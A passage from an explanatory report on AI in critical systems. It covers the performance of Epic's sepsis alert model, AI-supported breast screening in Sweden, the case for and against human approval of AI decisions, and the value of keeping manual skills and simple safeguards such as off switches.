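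The company's response to an alarm matters just as much. If an inspection costs $2,000, the false alarms cost about $240,000 a year. If the company replaces a $200,000 part after every alarm without inspecting it, the false alarms cost about $24 million a year. The risk of replacing parts too early therefore comes mainly from skipping the inspection.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a low base rate, and hundreds of American hospitals have adopted a model that warns of it. Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released the model in 2018. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

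The first independent results were poor. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model had an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis despite raising alerts in 18% of all stays. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals should do before launch. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later found a similar combined AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests.

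Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

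| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, yet at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis, largely because sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of visits. The burden looks heavier if staff want to know who will develop sepsis within 12 hours, because they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each such case.

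The 60% figure also overstates the model's performance. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total there. The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the launch, so this effect was probably small.

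In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston and found that a model's measured performance can depend on how its scores are counted. When they counted each stay once and used its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff see them, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They used the version without local tuning, which may explain part of the gap. By a similar measure, the tuned models in Wong and colleagues' study scored 0.75 to 0.85.

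Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts for a period, such as eight hours, to reduce the load on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then silences the later, correct one. A hospital that needs fewer alerts could still allow an alert during the silent period if the score rises sharply, though neither study tested this.

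By the threshold rule, checking every flagged patient is worthwhile if missing a case does about three to seven times as much harm as an unnecessary check. Missing a case almost certainly does that much more harm than an unnecessary bedside check by a nurse. The comparison is less clear for strong antibiotics, because an uninfected patient gets the side effects and no benefit.

An alert also helps only if staff don't already know the patient has sepsis. In the 2021 study, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one patient it could have helped for every 38 stays with alerts. The second version seems more useful in this respect, since its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But neither Wong and colleagues nor Tuttle and colleagues measured whether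 fewer patients died. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish mammography trial described earlier, known as MASAI, had more favourable results and includes the outcomes that the sepsis studies lack. AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so the average examination needed 1.1 readings instead of the standard two. This accounts for the 44% reduction in reading work that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

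The trial's final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. It does show that AI did not increase them by more than 20%, which is what it was designed to test. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

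Finding more cancers can have a downside, because some would never have harmed the patient. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The rest of the extra cancers would have appeared later or not at all. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Cancer rates at the next screening would be a better test, because fewer cancers should remain to be found then if AI mainly finds them earlier.

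AI did not lead to many more unnecessary examinations. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which doctors recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Results elsewhere were similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark's national programme while false positives fell. It also reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial. Many Swedish regions have started using the method, and England has begun a larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

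The Swedish method kept a person in every decision but dropped the second person where the risk was low. It cut the reading work of radiologists, who are in short supply, by nearly half, and screening found more cancers. This is a good model for other safeguards, because it directs human attention to where an error is most likely. But it also makes screening dependent on the software. For 100,000 women, radiologists would do about 112,000 readings with AI and 200,000 without it. If a region employed only enough radiologists for the smaller number and the software failed, their reading work would rise by almost 80%. A screening programme can let mammograms wait for a few days, but a control room usually can't postpone its decisions.

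### The argument for a person in every decision

Some people want a person to approve every decision that AI makes in a critical system. The argument needs five premises:

1. A model will sometimes be wrong in ways its designers did not foresee.
2. Some of those errors will cause severe harm.
3. A person can recognise enough of them.
4. That person has the time and power to stop them.
5. The person's own mistakes and delays do less harm than the errors they prevent.

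The first premise is hard to dispute. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI handles uncertainty well when past data can represent it, but struggles with cascading failures and crises outside its training assumptions. More capable models should make fewer errors in ordinary conditions, but any model has few records of crises to learn from.

The second premise is true of some decisions but not of many others, such as small changes to a data centre's cooling. Requiring staff to approve such decisions takes attention they need for other work.

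The evidence on the third premise is mixed. A forecaster who steps outside can tell that 25 °C is wrong, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not recognize that the model was biased, even when they were given explanations. In the milk container example, a person's doubts should not change the decision.

The fourth premise fails whenever the available time is too short, as when equipment must counter a grid disturbance in a tenth of a second. The fifth is the break-even rule for supervisors, which becomes harder to meet as models improve.

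The argument therefore supports involving a person in some decisions, but not in every one. Sharma and Pursiainen themselves reach a more moderate conclusion, bounded autonomy, in which AI acts alone only within set limits.

Opponents add that people can die while a system waits for human approval. Suppose a gas company's model can close a valve when it detects a leak. In a year it raises 100 real alarms and 550 false ones, the same proportion as in the base-rate example. Each unnecessary closure costs $1,000. If a person has to approve every closure, they reject 90% of the false alarms, which saves $495,000. But 1% of the real leaks explode during the five minutes that approval takes, and the person also rejects two real alarms by mistake. Few people would accept one explosion a year and two leaks that keep flowing in exchange for $495,000. In a real case, Auto GCAS has saved pilots who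 would have hit the ground if it had waited for their approval.

Defenders of human supervision have a good reply. They worry about actions that are hard to undo, and closing a gas valve puts the system in a safe state. A gas company could let the software close valves immediately but require a person to approve reopening them. This captures most of the benefit of both automation and supervision, but only where a safe state exists. Disconnecting a district from the power grid by mistake, for example, causes immediate harm.

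Another argument for having people approve an AI's decisions is that it keeps them able to make those decisions themselves. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this as a benefit of having a human in the loop, along with the context operators can add, because it maintains the training staff need in an emergency. Error rates measured while the AI is working don't capture this benefit.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) shows how large the omission could be, using a mathematical illustration of organisations that rely on automated checkers of different quality.

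| | Most informative checker | Least informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed over the long run | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| Errors missed while the checker is interrupted | 41.3% | 23.0% |

The better checker has a much higher expected value. An organisation that has to keep a minimum standard during an interruption might still prefer the worse one, or pay for extra human capacity alongside the better one. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. For a service that people cannot do without for even a day, a guaranteed minimum seems more appropriate than a good average.

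The figures come from a model, not from real organisations, and assume that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. If a storm both interrupts the checker and causes more errors, the long-run advantage of the better checker shrinks. However, staff can partly compensate by being more cautious while the checker is down, since many false alarms are tolerable for a few hours but not all year. In the same illustration, an organisation with a checker of intermediate quality detects 50.0% of errors when the checker is down at a 5% false alarm rate, and 78.9% at a 20% rate.

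Requiring human approval for every decision is a slow way to preserve people's skills, and it may not preserve them well if people nearly always click "yes". Regular drills and manual forecasts can exercise the same skills without delaying urgent decisions. Human approval is therefore most justified for decisions that are slow, hard to reverse and unusual enough that a person may have information the model lacks, such as taking a power plant out of service for a month.

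### Building in resilience early

In *Load-Bearing*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of critical infrastructure should add safeguards now, because adding them later will be difficult and far more expensive. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other. A grid may need AI to run well, while the AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore disable the software that operators want to use to restore power.

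Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. The comparison is fair on cost, since equipment is usually harder to secure after installation. But it doesn't show that utilities should have waited, because those connections also brought benefits. Pendleton and colleagues do not ask for a halt either, and they think the current investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost of making it resilient.

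An operator can use expected value to decide whether to build in a safeguard now or wait until it is needed. If the safeguard would cost $1 million to build in now and $5 million to add later, building it now is cheaper on average when the chance of needing it is above 20%. That threshold is lower if harm could occur while the operator waits.

The main objection to adopting safeguards early is that they may not suit later technology. A team hired to check every output of a weak model could do harm once the model is accurate, and a rule written for today's software may block better software in a few years. This is a good reason to be careful with safeguards that depend on how a particular model works. It is a weak objection to logging inputs and outputs, keeping a switch that turns the AI off, or checking that sensor data are up to date, because these cost little and remain useful after an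 upgrade.

The ability to run a system by hand is the most urgent safeguard to preserve. A company can install a data check within weeks, but it may need years to train people to run a grid manually, and those who could teach them may have retired. A company that plans to cut staff should therefore weigh the savings against the cost of rebuilding that ability.
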